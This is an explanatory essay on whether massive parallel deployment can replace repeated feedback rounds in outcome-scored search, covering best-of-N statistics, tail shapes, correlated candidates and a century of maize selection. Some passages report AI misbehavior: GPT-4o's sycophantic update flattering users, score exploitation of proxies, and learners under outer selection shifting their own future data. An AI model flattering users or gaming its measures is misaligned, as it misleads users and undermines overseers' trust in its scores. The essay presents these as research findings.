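# Whether massive parallel deployment can replace fast repeated rounds in search scored by real-world outcomes

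## What is being compared when breadth is set against depth?

An outcome-scored search is a loop that produces candidates, tries them in the world, and uses the measured results to choose or improve them. Farmers who breed wheat from their best-yielding plants run such a search, and so do companies that test versions of a web page on visitors. The loop can try more candidates at the same time, which is breadth, or go through more successive rounds of feedback, which is depth. Slow results limit depth, because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. Breadth may still be plentiful, especially for a company with millions of users and a language model that can write millions of candidates. Whether plentiful breadth can make up for limited depth depends on what exactly one counts.

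Suppose a language model, the *generator*, writes a thousand versions of an advertisement. Each version is a *candidate*. The operator shows each one to a thousand people and keeps the version with the highest click rate, the *incumbent*. One showing of one version to one person, ending in a click or no click, is a *trial*. All million trials belong to a single *round*, because the operator chose them before knowing any result. Breadth, written N, is the number of different candidates in a round, not trials, so here it is a thousand. Depth, written T, is the number of rounds. If the operator then asks for a thousand variations on the incumbent and tests those too, depth is two. *Latency* is the time from starting a round to having results that can shape the next, including any retraining, checking and approval.

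The *budget*, C, is the total number of candidates tried. If every round has the same size,

C = T × N.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to searches in which a fixed language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best one seeds the next round. With a budget of 512, T = 1 means generating all 512 candidates before seeing any scores and keeping the best one, a method called *best-of-N*. When T = C, the search is purely sequential, and the model writes one candidate at a time with access to every earlier score. Sixteen rounds of 32 fall between these extremes. All three use 512 candidates, but they take very different amounts of time. If each score takes a week to arrive, best-of-N finishes in a week and the sequential search in nearly ten years.

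Meta runs a real version of the ad example, and its breadth is easy to miscount. On Facebook, an advertiser types an ad, a language model suggests rewordings, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions for Facebook's delivery system to show. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new model for this job, trained on past click data, and a ten-week test against its predecessor. The test covered about 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, and the new model raised click rates by 6.7%. As a search over models, the test had a breadth of two. As a search over ad texts, it had a breadth of about 18 variations per advertiser, not 640,000, because a bookshop's ad does not compete with a plumber's.

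### Three things a million users can mean

Suppose an operator can show something to a million people tomorrow. Showing all of them the same candidate is repeated measurement, which makes the estimate of that candidate's performance more precise but provides no information about other candidates. For an ad with a true click rate of 2%, the standard error of the measured rate after m showings is √(0.02 × 0.98 / m), or about 0.44 percentage points after a thousand showings and 0.014 after a million.

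The operator can instead show each of a million people a different candidate. This is breadth proper, and its weakness is that it measures each candidate imprecisely. If the ads all have click rates near 2%, about 20,000 of them get a click and tie for first place, most of them by luck. Real searches split their users between precision and breadth, as in the example of a thousand versions with a thousand viewers each. The candidates also have to differ in ways that matter. The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent candidates that a set is equivalent to, and for a thousand near-copies of one slogan it is far below a thousand.

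The remaining possibility is to vary many components at once. Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, did this at Amazon with a promotional message whose parts could combine into 48 layouts. An ordinary A/B test, which splits users at random between an old version and a new one, copes badly with hundreds or thousands of alternatives. So their algorithm estimated the effect of each component and of each pair of components, and steered traffic toward layouts that looked good or still uncertain. After a week the message was winning 21% more conversions than the median layout. The economy comes from the assumption that combinations of three or more components add little. Ten slots with eight options each give about a billion layouts, yet a model with only single and pairwise effects has 2,961 weights to learn. (The week was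 not one round, either. The algorithm kept adjusting as responses came in.)

Combining experiments can produce a very large number of possible versions, but that number does not measure breadth. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) reported that over 250 experiments ran on a typical day and almost every user was in about 15 of them, so each user saw one of 30 billion possible versions of the search engine. Rather than measuring each version, Bing measured the average effect of each change across users who differed in everything else, which gave it a few hundred results in parallel with fairly few resources.

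A product with one deployed model has plenty of repeated measurement but much less of the other two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT over about a year. The company tried each promising version on a small number of users before a general release. The search is very narrow when counted in model versions but wider when counted in replies, since every conversation produces new text and OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. But those replies answer different questions, and they all come from one model with one set of tendencies.

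OpenAI used a form of combined variation, testing many small training changes separately and then merging them into one update. The effects of separate changes may not add up when they are merged. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused this behavior. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

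### Latency and the number of rounds

The number of rounds that fit in a year is 8,760 hours divided by the latency. The last column below assumes that the search can test a million candidates a year, whatever its latency.

| Latency | Rounds in one year | Rounds in ten years | Candidates per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours | about 1,750 | about 17,500 | about 570 |
| One week | 52 | 520 | about 19,200 |
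| One quarter | 4 | 40 | 250,000 |
| Two years | one every two years | 5 | 2,000,000 |

The top row has a real example. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop of about five hours for a coding model at the software company Cursor. The bottom row is roughly the position of anyone who wants to know whether a new business survives its second year. Both searches try ten million candidates in a decade, but the search in the top row can correct course thousands of times more often.

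Latency is the time a full round takes, which can be much longer than the time users take to react. A thumbs-down reaches OpenAI within moments of the reply, but with five major updates in a year, each round of model versions took more than two months on average. Starting new rounds before earlier ones finish doesn't help much. An operator whose outcome takes two years to observe could launch a batch every week, but each batch could use only the results of batches launched at least two years before it. After ten years, the longest chain in which one result shaped the next candidate would have about five links.

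A *proxy score* shortens the wait by replacing the outcome that matters with a quicker or cheaper measurement. Meta's advertisers mostly want purchases, but purchases are so rare that Jiang and colleagues used clicks, which are a less noisy signal. They then trained a second model on past pairs of ads that differed only in their text, to predict which text would attract more clicks. They trained the ad-writing model against these predictions, which are one step further from purchases than clicks are, so it could go through many rounds without any new users seeing an ad. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same two-level arrangement in companies and living things, where a slow outer loop that runs on ground truth, such as bankruptcy or death, trains and restrains a fast inner loop that may be misguided. The inner loop is at risk of *score exploitation*,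 in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the measurement rather than by doing what the measurement was meant to reward.

For some tasks the outcome hardly arrives at all. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, build their essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* on this difficulty. An outcome-based system, in their terms, learns from final results. A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and people supervise the steps directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, not because they had launched a thousand telescopes and kept the best design. A business adviser could likewise learn from the profits that followed its advice, or from a supervisor's judgment of the advice beforehand. (Mixtures are possible, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most systems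 to be mixtures.)

They worry about which tasks supply outcomes. For forecasts over decades, government policy or research on AI safety, they say that collecting outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Trying to keep people watching videos, or to persuade them in a short conversation, gives results at once. So outcome-based training should improve persuasion well before it improves policy, and they see process-based methods as the way to make AI useful on the slow tasks. They also think outcome-based systems will eventually game their measures, however quickly results arrive. But their claim about slow tasks depends on speed, and it weakens if an enormously broad search can get what it needs from a handful of late results.

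### Optimization around a model without goals

The answter matters for AI safety because people are often reassured when a model has no goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* challenges that reassurance with a thought experiment. Its model only predicts text and has no memory, plans or preferences about the world. Asked for a better way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it writes a short script that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. In the story's worse outcome, someone runs the script, and programs that work better displace the others until the whole collection optimizes hard for paperclips. The essay places this process outside the model: "it is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". The story is fiction and assumes an extremely capable text predictor, but its logical point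 applies beyond the example: a loop can select strongly for a result that no part of it represents as a goal.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) provide better evidence in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They used learners that reduce only their present error and therefore gain nothing by changing the future. In one test, the learner had to predict two numbers that average zero. The best immediate answer was zero for both, but a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way predicted zero for both. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the measure of error stayed the same, the learners often came to guess above 0.5, which altered their own future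 data.

Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news recommender, where outer selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They built the simulation so that recommendations could influence users, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect on a real platform. It does show that inspecting only the short-sighted learner would have missed the change. Their remedy was to rotate learners among environments so that none could benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

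Language models respond to this kind of pressure too. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on audience feedback in simulated sales, elections and social media, and found that misaligned behavior increased along with performance. But a real electorate takes years to give the feedback that simulated voters give immediately. How much of the effect would remain with that delay depends on how well many parallel deployments can replace fast repeated rounds.

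### Two expectations about slow outcomes

Many writers expect slow outcomes to keep such loops weak. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". On this view, an AI that improved itself inside a datacenter would get better at its benchmarks but improve much less at business or war. Reed thinks simulation would not solve this, because the relevant data often does not exist until customers or opponents react. The computer scientist Narayanan similarly argues, in slides published by the World Bank, that AI now has to learn by doing, so adoption limits how fast innovation can proceed. The slides give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

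Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds an objection that concerns breadth as much as depth. Building a company or winning an election may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to see which one mattered. A million campaigns in different towns would provide many trials, but each would be a trial of a different election.

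Yet Patel also gives the clearest statement of the opposite view, that scale will make up for slowness. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will improve mainly through experience gathered in wide deployment. The essay imagines a model that changes every day as it learns from millions of work sessions, with growing returns to whichever company has the most users. In an earlier passage, quoted in Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel goes further and suggests that once models can learn on the job as people do, pooling the experience of every deployed copy might be enough for an intelligence explosion, even without better algorithms.

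*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on intelligence more than on the number of users. A smarter experimenter runs faster, more informative experiments, runs more of them in parallel, and learns more from each. Some waiting remains, according to the page, which gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour of shopping takes as long as before.

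Reed and Patel both expect the important learning to come from deployment, and the experiments page concedes that waiting sets a minimum on how long the work takes. The positions differ over how much of the wait is unavoidable. Reed's phrase combines two separate requirements, interaction with the real world and serial time. A million copies can all interact with the world in the same month, but they cannot divide serial time among themselves. The copies can do nearly all the work at once if later trials are useful mainly because there are more of them. But if later trials are useful because they are designed using earlier results, most of the million copies will be running early attempts at an experiment that nobody yet knows how to design.

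## How much does one round of selection gain from more trials?

Best-of-N has only one round, so any gain comes from breadth. To calculate that gain, we assume for now that every measurement is exact, so the top scorer is the best candidate, and we set aside the separate problems of noise and delay. We also assume that the true click rates of the thousand ad versions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The gain is then how far above 2% we expect the best version's click rate to be.

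A thousand draws should contain about one version that is good enough to beat 999 in a thousand. So the best of N candidates lies near the value x at which N × P(X > x) = 1, where P(X > x) is the chance that a single candidate beats x. For a normal distribution, with x in standard deviations above the mean, this chance shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting that equal to 1/N and solving for x gives

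x ≈ √(2 ln N).

The shortcut slightly overestimates the expected best, because the true tail is thinner than e^(−x²/2). If Φ(x) is the chance that one candidate falls below x, the chance that all N do is Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the best candidate's score, so the expected best is exactly the integral of x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) over all x, where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral, which has to be evaluated numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute or approximate the result.

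| Candidates (N) | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | √(2 ln N) | log₂ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 19.9 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 | 6.79 | 33.2 |

The best of a thousand ads should therefore get a click rate of about 2.65%, and the best of a million about 2.97%. Returns diminish fast. Going from one candidate to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from one million to two million adds less than 0.14. It takes about two million candidates to get twice the gain of a hundred.

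The gain is also proportional to the generator's spread, and the operator may find it easier to increase the spread than to run more trials. Suppose a second generator has the same average quality but twice the standard deviation. The best of a hundred of its candidates should be 5.02 of the original standard deviations above the mean, which beats the best of a million from the first generator.

The best of a large sample depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the scores, so if that tail is close to normal, one can fit a normal curve to the top scores in a small sample and extrapolate to a large N. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) examines 5,000 scores for each of two partly written answers to a competition mathematics problem. A small language model completed the answers, and a reward model, which is trained to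 grade answers, scored them. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely matched a normal curve. These scores were a model's grades, and sales or profits may have quite different tails.

### Twenty bits from a million candidates

Selection can also be measured in *bits*, which don't depend on the shape of the distribution. Keeping the better half of a set of candidates is one bit, keeping the best quarter is two, and keeping the best of N is log₂ N. A million candidates give about 20 bits, enough to specify about four random letters of the alphabet. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates.

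The same idea tells us how far best-of-N can move a generator away from its usual behavior. Rank the generator's possible outputs by score, and let u be the fraction that a given output beats. Best-of-N makes that output N · u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, and it works out to

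ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For a million candidates, the formula gives a divergence of 12.8 in natural-log units, or 18.5 bits. Researchers long used this formula as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, using the counterexample of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N almost always returns the good output after a few draws, but that output's probability can only rise from a half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, however large N becomes. The formula is close to exact when the generator has so many possible outputs that a sample rarely contains the same one twice.

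Beirami and colleagues also show that the *win rate*, the chance that the selected output beats a fresh one from the same generator, is at most N/(N + 1) for N candidates. This bound is already 91% with ten candidates. The win rate has little room to improve after the first few dozen, so a high win rate is weak evidence of a strong search.

For broad searches, the more important limit is that picking the best of N outputs cannot make any output more than N times as likely as the generator made it. If a generator writes a certain brilliant ad once in ten billion tries, best-of-a-million will return it at most once in ten thousand searches. Selection also makes ordinary outputs very unlikely to be returned. When the KL divergence is averaged over the generator's usual outputs instead of the selected ones, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024)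 bounds it at N − 1 − ln N, which is nearly a million for a million candidates.

### A ceiling on quality

Each additional bit of selection requires twice as many trials, so selection soon runs out of candidates when a task has many independent requirements. Suppose a project needs someone in the top tenth of the population at each of ten unrelated skills. One person in ten billion qualifies, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Testing ten billion people would yield 33.2 bits, so there aren't enough people to get a 34th bit, whatever the test costs. Teaching someone two skills takes roughly the time for the first plus the time for the second, so training time grows in proportion to the number of skills, while the number of people to test grows exponentially.

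Skills are often correlated. People who are good at mathematics are more often good at programming too, so far more than one in ten billion may pass all ten tests. But if a general ability explains the correlation, the employer can select for that ability first. Within the selected group, the skills are then close to independent, and the number of candidates needed again grows exponentially with the number of remaining requirements.

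A second objection is that selection is easier than the arithmetic suggests, since it happens in parallel and people do most of it themselves. Nearly everyone on Earth rules themselves out of a job in genetic engineering without anyone testing them. I find this persuasive about the effort needed per bit, but it doesn't raise the maximum gain, because self-selection can only pick from people who already exist.

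Some abilities may be hard to teach however much an employer spends, and getting from the top 3% to the top 0.1% in one skill may take much more than twice the effort of reaching the top 3%. An employer also needs a test to tell whether training is working, and can often use that test to select people instead. A sensible employer selects for abilities that are hard to teach, including the capacity to learn, and trains the rest.

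Unlike humanity, a language model has no fixed population, so an operator can keep asking for candidates until the budget runs out. But the number of candidates needed still doubles with each additional bit of selection. Sixty bits would take about 10^18 candidates, more than any plausible number of users could try. The counterpart of training is to improve one promising candidate step by step, which requires feedback between steps and therefore more rounds.

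### The shape of the tail

All the gains stated in standard deviations above assume a normal distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three kinds of limiting distribution. One applies to normal and similar light-tailed distributions, another to heavy-tailed distributions, and the third to quantities with a fixed upper limit.

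When quality has an upper limit, extra trials soon add little. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of N candidates is N/(N + 1). That is about 0.91 for ten candidates, and testing a million instead would raise it by less than 0.1.

Heavy tails reverse the picture. In a *power law* with exponent α, the chance that a candidate exceeds x times the lowest possible value is x^(−α). The condition N × P(X > x) = 1 becomes N × x^(−α) = 1, which gives

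x ≈ N^(1/α).

Take α = 2, so that results ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. The best of a hundred candidates is then typically about 10 times the lowest value, and the best of a million about 1,000 times. The same increase in breadth raises the normal result from 2.51 to 4.86 standard deviations. So ten thousand times as many trials buy a hundredfold improvement in one world and rather less than a doubling in the other. (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the average of the largest draw in full. Its exponent is one higher, because it describes the density and not the tail. For α = 2 and a million draws the average is about 1,770, pulled up by rare enormous winners.)

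The gain depends heavily on the exponent. With α = 4 the best of a million trials is only about 32 times the lowest value, while with α = 1 it is a million times. Whether a huge number of trials can make up for a lack of rounds therefore depends on the tail of outcomes. Many trials alone can achieve a lot if the products of a search sell the way books do, with a few titles far ahead of the rest, but probably not if the products resemble variations in the wording of a button.

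At large N the tail can even overrule the average. Yano and colleagues consider two normally distributed groups in one sample, the first with a higher mean and the second with a larger standard deviation. The second group's best member catches up at roughly

N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. A search with a hundred candidates would usually pick from the group with the higher mean, while a search with a million would usually pick from the more variable group. Picking from the more variable group is fine when the score is accurate, but in the case Yano and colleagues care about, that group consists of wrong answers that a reward model sometimes overrates.

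### All-or-nothing success

Some candidates either work or don't, like a key or a proof. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success, known as *coverage*, is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each candidate's chance of success, p, is one in a million. A thousand candidates have a 0.1% chance of containing a success, and a hundred thousand have a 9.5% chance. A million have a 63% chance, not 100%, because some samples of that size contain several successes and others contain none. Three million candidates raise the chance to 95%, and with ten million the chance of finding no success is about one in 22,000.

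Up to about 1/p candidates, doubling the number of trials nearly doubles the chance of success, so running more trials at once helps most in this range. A company that can run a million trials at once may find in one round what a company limited to a thousand would probably miss in a hundred rounds of blind guessing. Beyond about 1/p candidates, the returns fall sharply. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the increase in the chance of success from one further candidate after k of them as p(1 − p)^k.

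The formula is for one task, and using it with the average p of many tasks overestimates the share solved. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives an example in which half the tasks are impossible (p = 0) and half are certain (p = 1). Two attempts at each task solve half of them, but the formula predicts three quarters if given the average p of 1/2. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that with a more realistic mixture, in which some tasks have very small p, the unsolved share falls only as a power of N. If it falls as 1/√N, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that no amount of sampling helps on tasks where p is zero.

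A search also has to identify its successes, which is easy when a key opens a lock but hard when one ad's slogan is only slightly better than another's. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* works through the example of a selector that picks a correct candidate 88% of the time when there is one. A search using that selector delivers a correct candidate at most 88% of the time, however many candidates it generates.

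More trials also turn up more rare failures, by the same arithmetic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers who deploy a model for a million queries have to allow for the one-in-a-million query, which a test with a thousand queries will almost certainly miss. They found that the risk from the worst queries grows predictably with the number of queries, so developers can extrapolate from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at up to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. An outcome-scored search at this scale will therefore produce behavior that nobody saw in testing, and will keep that behavior if it scores well.

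### When the candidates resemble one another

So far the candidates have been independent draws. Those from a single generator usually share something, such as a style, a strategy or a mistaken assumption about the customer. Suppose the quality of every candidate is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures for Correlated Normal* (2023) uses a convenient way to write this, which splits each quality into a part common to all, with variance ρ, and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. The common part raises or lowers every candidate together, so it is useless for choosing among them. Only the separate parts compete, and therefore

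expected best = √(1 − ρ) × (expected best of N independent candidates).

If candidates' scores have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the best of a million should be 3.44 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 2,000 independent candidates. With ρ = 0.9, it should be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the best of ten independent candidates.

A different formula for the effective number of trials, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), applies when someone averages correlated results to estimate a shared quantity. It levels off at 1/ρ as N grows. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) uses it to argue that at ρ = 0.1, a hundred or a thousand positive results from the same generator and analysis provide only as much evidence as about ten independent ones. The same correlation does much less harm when the goal is to find the best candidate, since a million candidates are still worth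 nearly 300,000 independent ones. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), on the automated discovery of strategies, keeps the formula out of the threshold that a strategy must beat to rule out luck, because many near-copies in a running search would lower the effective number and make the threshold easier to pass.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' outputs are, using 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared answers by *embedding similarity*, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between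 0.1 and 0.2.

Much of the similarity in those figures comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for the shared request.

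Counting ideas is more informative for a search. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and a language model labeled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86, about as much variety as if the answers had split almost evenly between two comparisons. This measure gives little weight to rare ideas, but a search for the best idea can benefit from one that appears only once. The 617 answers contained eleven different comparisons. If only the comparison mattered to readers, and the eleven were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would be expected to score 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, against about 3.1 for the best of 617 independent ideas. The other trials would test the same comparisons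 again, and more than 500 of them would be testing rivers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so most requests should produce more varied ideas.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of content, wording and form. Answers to the same request had an embedding distance (higher means less alike) of 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, compared with 0.895 for random pairs. Wording varied much more than these distances suggest, and embedding similarity matched human judgments of meaning only moderately. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, they found that answers from the same model had become more alike, with less variation on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models had not become more alike, and the differences between them grew on 14 of the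 21 measures that changed significantly. An operator who draws every candidate from one new model may therefore get less variety per trial than two years ago, and has more reason to mix models.

These figures can't go directly into the formula for the expected best, which needs the correlation between outcomes, ρ. A similarity of 0.8 between two texts doesn't imply a correlation of 0.8 between their sales. Changing one word in a slogan can make it perform very differently, and slogans with no words in common can fail for the same reason. To estimate ρ, an operator has to test the candidates and see how much their results vary.

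Some of the lost variety is easy to recover. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate parallel requests with a single request for a list of candidates, and with requests that showed the model its earlier answers. Both alternatives gave more varied candidates of comparable quality. The model has to write some of these candidates one after another, but it needs no real-world results in between, so the operator can still test them all in the same round.

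## What do repeated rounds add that a larger single round cannot?

A second round can start from the best result of the first. Suppose an operator tests a million ads, keeps the best, and then tests a million variations on it. Suppose also that the variations are on average as good as that ad and differ from one another as much as the original ads did. If quality is normally distributed and measured exactly, each round gains 4.86 standard deviations, the expected best of a million draws. Two rounds gain 9.7, and ten rounds gain 48.6.

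A single round would need about 5 × 10^21 candidates to gain 9.7 standard deviations, more than 2 × 10^15 times the two million candidates in the two rounds. The second round gains so much because it starts from the first winner. An ad as good as that winner turns up about once in 1.7 million draws from the original generator, but half of the candidates in the second round are better.

Each further round widens the difference. T rounds of N candidates gain about T × √(2 ln N), and a single round of M candidates gains about √(2 ln M). The two gains are equal when

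M = N^(T²).

This shortcut overestimates M, but for ten rounds of a million candidates each, the exact value still has more than 500 digits. Repeated rounds also help in small searches, where two rounds of ten candidates gain 3.08 standard deviations, about as much as one round of 600.

### Where the simple model fails

The model can't hold for long, because with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the ads' click rate would pass 100% in the 101st round. Most searches slow down well before they reach a ceiling like that.

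The candidates may come to resemble each other, which would shrink the gain from each round. If their spread halves after every round, the gains are 4.86, 2.43, 1.22 and so on, and their total never exceeds 9.72. If the spread falls by only a tenth each time, the limit is 48.6.

Most changes to a good design make it worse. Suppose the variations average three standard deviations below the current design, so that only one in 740 beats it. A round of a hundred candidates then has only a 13% chance of containing an improvement, while a round of a million still gains 1.86 standard deviations. The size of a round can therefore matter more late in a search than early, because the time spent waiting for results is wasted if the round contains no improvement.

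Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* expresses the need for variation as a formula for living populations. If V is the variance of the logarithm of fitness, and N is the population size after an adjustment for random fluctuations in who reproduces, one generation of selection can transmit at most about

½ ln(1 + N × V)

units of information from the environment to the population. When V is zero, selection achieves nothing at any population size. When N × V is large, doubling the population adds about half a bit per generation. A second generation can add as much as the first did, provided the variation is still there.

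### Two hundred switches

How much later rounds add also depends on what the earlier results reveal. Imagine a product with 200 on/off switches, each with one right position. The switches have 2^200 possible settings, or about 1.6 × 10^60, and the operator can measure any setting's score exactly.

In the easiest version, each switch either raises or lowers the score, regardless of how the others are set. One round of 201 trials is then enough. The operator tries the product once with every switch off and once with each of the 200 switches on alone. Comparing each of those 200 results with the all-off result shows which switches should be on, so the operator can set them all correctly without having tried that combination.

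However, the operator has to use all 201 results, not just the best one. If the switches matter equally and the operator tries a million random settings, the best setting will have only about 134 switches right. A small round designed to be informative therefore works better than a round 5,000 times as large used only to pick the best setting.

Now suppose that a switch's effect shows only when all the earlier switches are right. Many processes with several stages work this way. For example, if a program can't open a file, we can't tell how well it would have analyzed the contents. The score is the number of right switches before the first wrong one. With a million trials, the operator can try every combination of the first 20 switches, because 2^20 is about a million. The operator keeps the combination that gets all 20 right, then tries every combination of the next 20, and finishes in ten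 rounds.

| Trials per round | Rounds needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 201 | up to 201 |
| about 1,000 (2^10) | 20 | about 20,000 |
| about a million (2^20) | 10 | about 10 million |
| about a trillion (2^40) | 5 | about 5.5 trillion |
| about 10^30 (2^100) | 2 | about 2.5 × 10^30 |
| about 10^60 (2^200) | 1 | about 1.6 × 10^60 |

Running more trials per round can replace rounds here, but halving the number of rounds means squaring the number of trials in each. Choosing the trials more cleverly would hardly help, because a trial with an early switch wrong gives no information about the later ones. Still, a million trials per round cut 201 rounds to ten, which saves a lot of time when each round takes a month.

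In the hardest version, every setting except the complete one scores zero. A failed trial rules out only the setting it tested, so it gives no guidance on where to look next. One round of ten million trials can therefore fully replace ten rounds of a million, but either approach has only about a 6 in 10^54 chance of success.

Picking out one setting from 2^200 takes 200 bits of information. Ten rounds of a million trials can supply 20 bits each, but only if partly right settings score better than wrong ones.

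### A century of selection for oil

These versions can be compared with real searches in biology, where a population supplies breadth and its generations supply depth. One of the longest on record began in 1896, when C.G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois started breeding maize for the composition of its kernels. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) describes the method. Hopkins had found that the kernels on one ear are nearly alike in composition, although ears differ widely, so the breeders could analyze a few rows of kernels from an ear and plant the rest. They began with 163 ears that averaged 4.70% oil and ranged from 3.84% to 6.02%. They planted the 24 ears with the most oil in an isolated plot, analyzed ears from the crop, planted those with the most oil, and repeated this every year. They planted the ears with the least oil in a separate plot.

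After ten generations, the high-oil strain averaged 7.37% oil, well above the best ear in the founding sample. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) follows the experiment past its hundredth generation, when the average had reached 22.4%. For most of that time the breeders kept about one ear in five, most recently 12 out of 60.

At 60 ears a year, a hundred generations use 6,000 ears. If Hopkins had instead analyzed 6,000 ears of the original maize in 1896 and kept the best one, it would probably have contained about 6.2% oil. This estimate assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points, which follows from Dudley's statement that the high and low strains differed by 14.06 points at generation 61, or 34 times the original standard deviation. The high-oil strain at generation 100 was about 43 of these standard deviations above its starting point.

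The maize improved more slowly than the simple model predicts. Selecting the top fifth of a normally distributed population gives parents averaging 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and in the model their offspring keep all of that advantage. In the first nine generations, the offspring kept about half of it, and oil content rose by 0.22 percentage points a year, or about half a standard deviation. Between generations 59 and 88, the offspring kept only 8% of their parents' advantage. Yet the strain still gained 0.16 points a year between generations 59 and 100, partly because oil content now varied more, in absolute terms, among ears in the high strain.

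The low-oil strain made no progress after generation 76, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* puts its plateau at almost 0% oil. The high-oil strain faced no such limit and did not run out of variation. After 48 generations, the breeders began selecting part of the high-oil strain for low oil to test whether useful variation remained, and its oil content fell.

Dudley attributes this supply mainly to the many genes that affect oil content, whose favorable versions were uncommon in 1896. An early estimate was 54 genetic factors, each with a favorable version at a frequency of about 25%. A plant inherits two copies of each factor, so if the factors were independent, a plant with the favorable version in all 108 places would have appeared about once in 10^65 plants. Hopkins's field contained most of the favorable versions, but no field could have contained a plant with two copies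 of each. Each generation of crossing among selected plants brought more of them together. Dudley also finds evidence that some genes' effects depend on other genes, which could make old variation newly useful. Other researchers argue that new mutations must have contributed.

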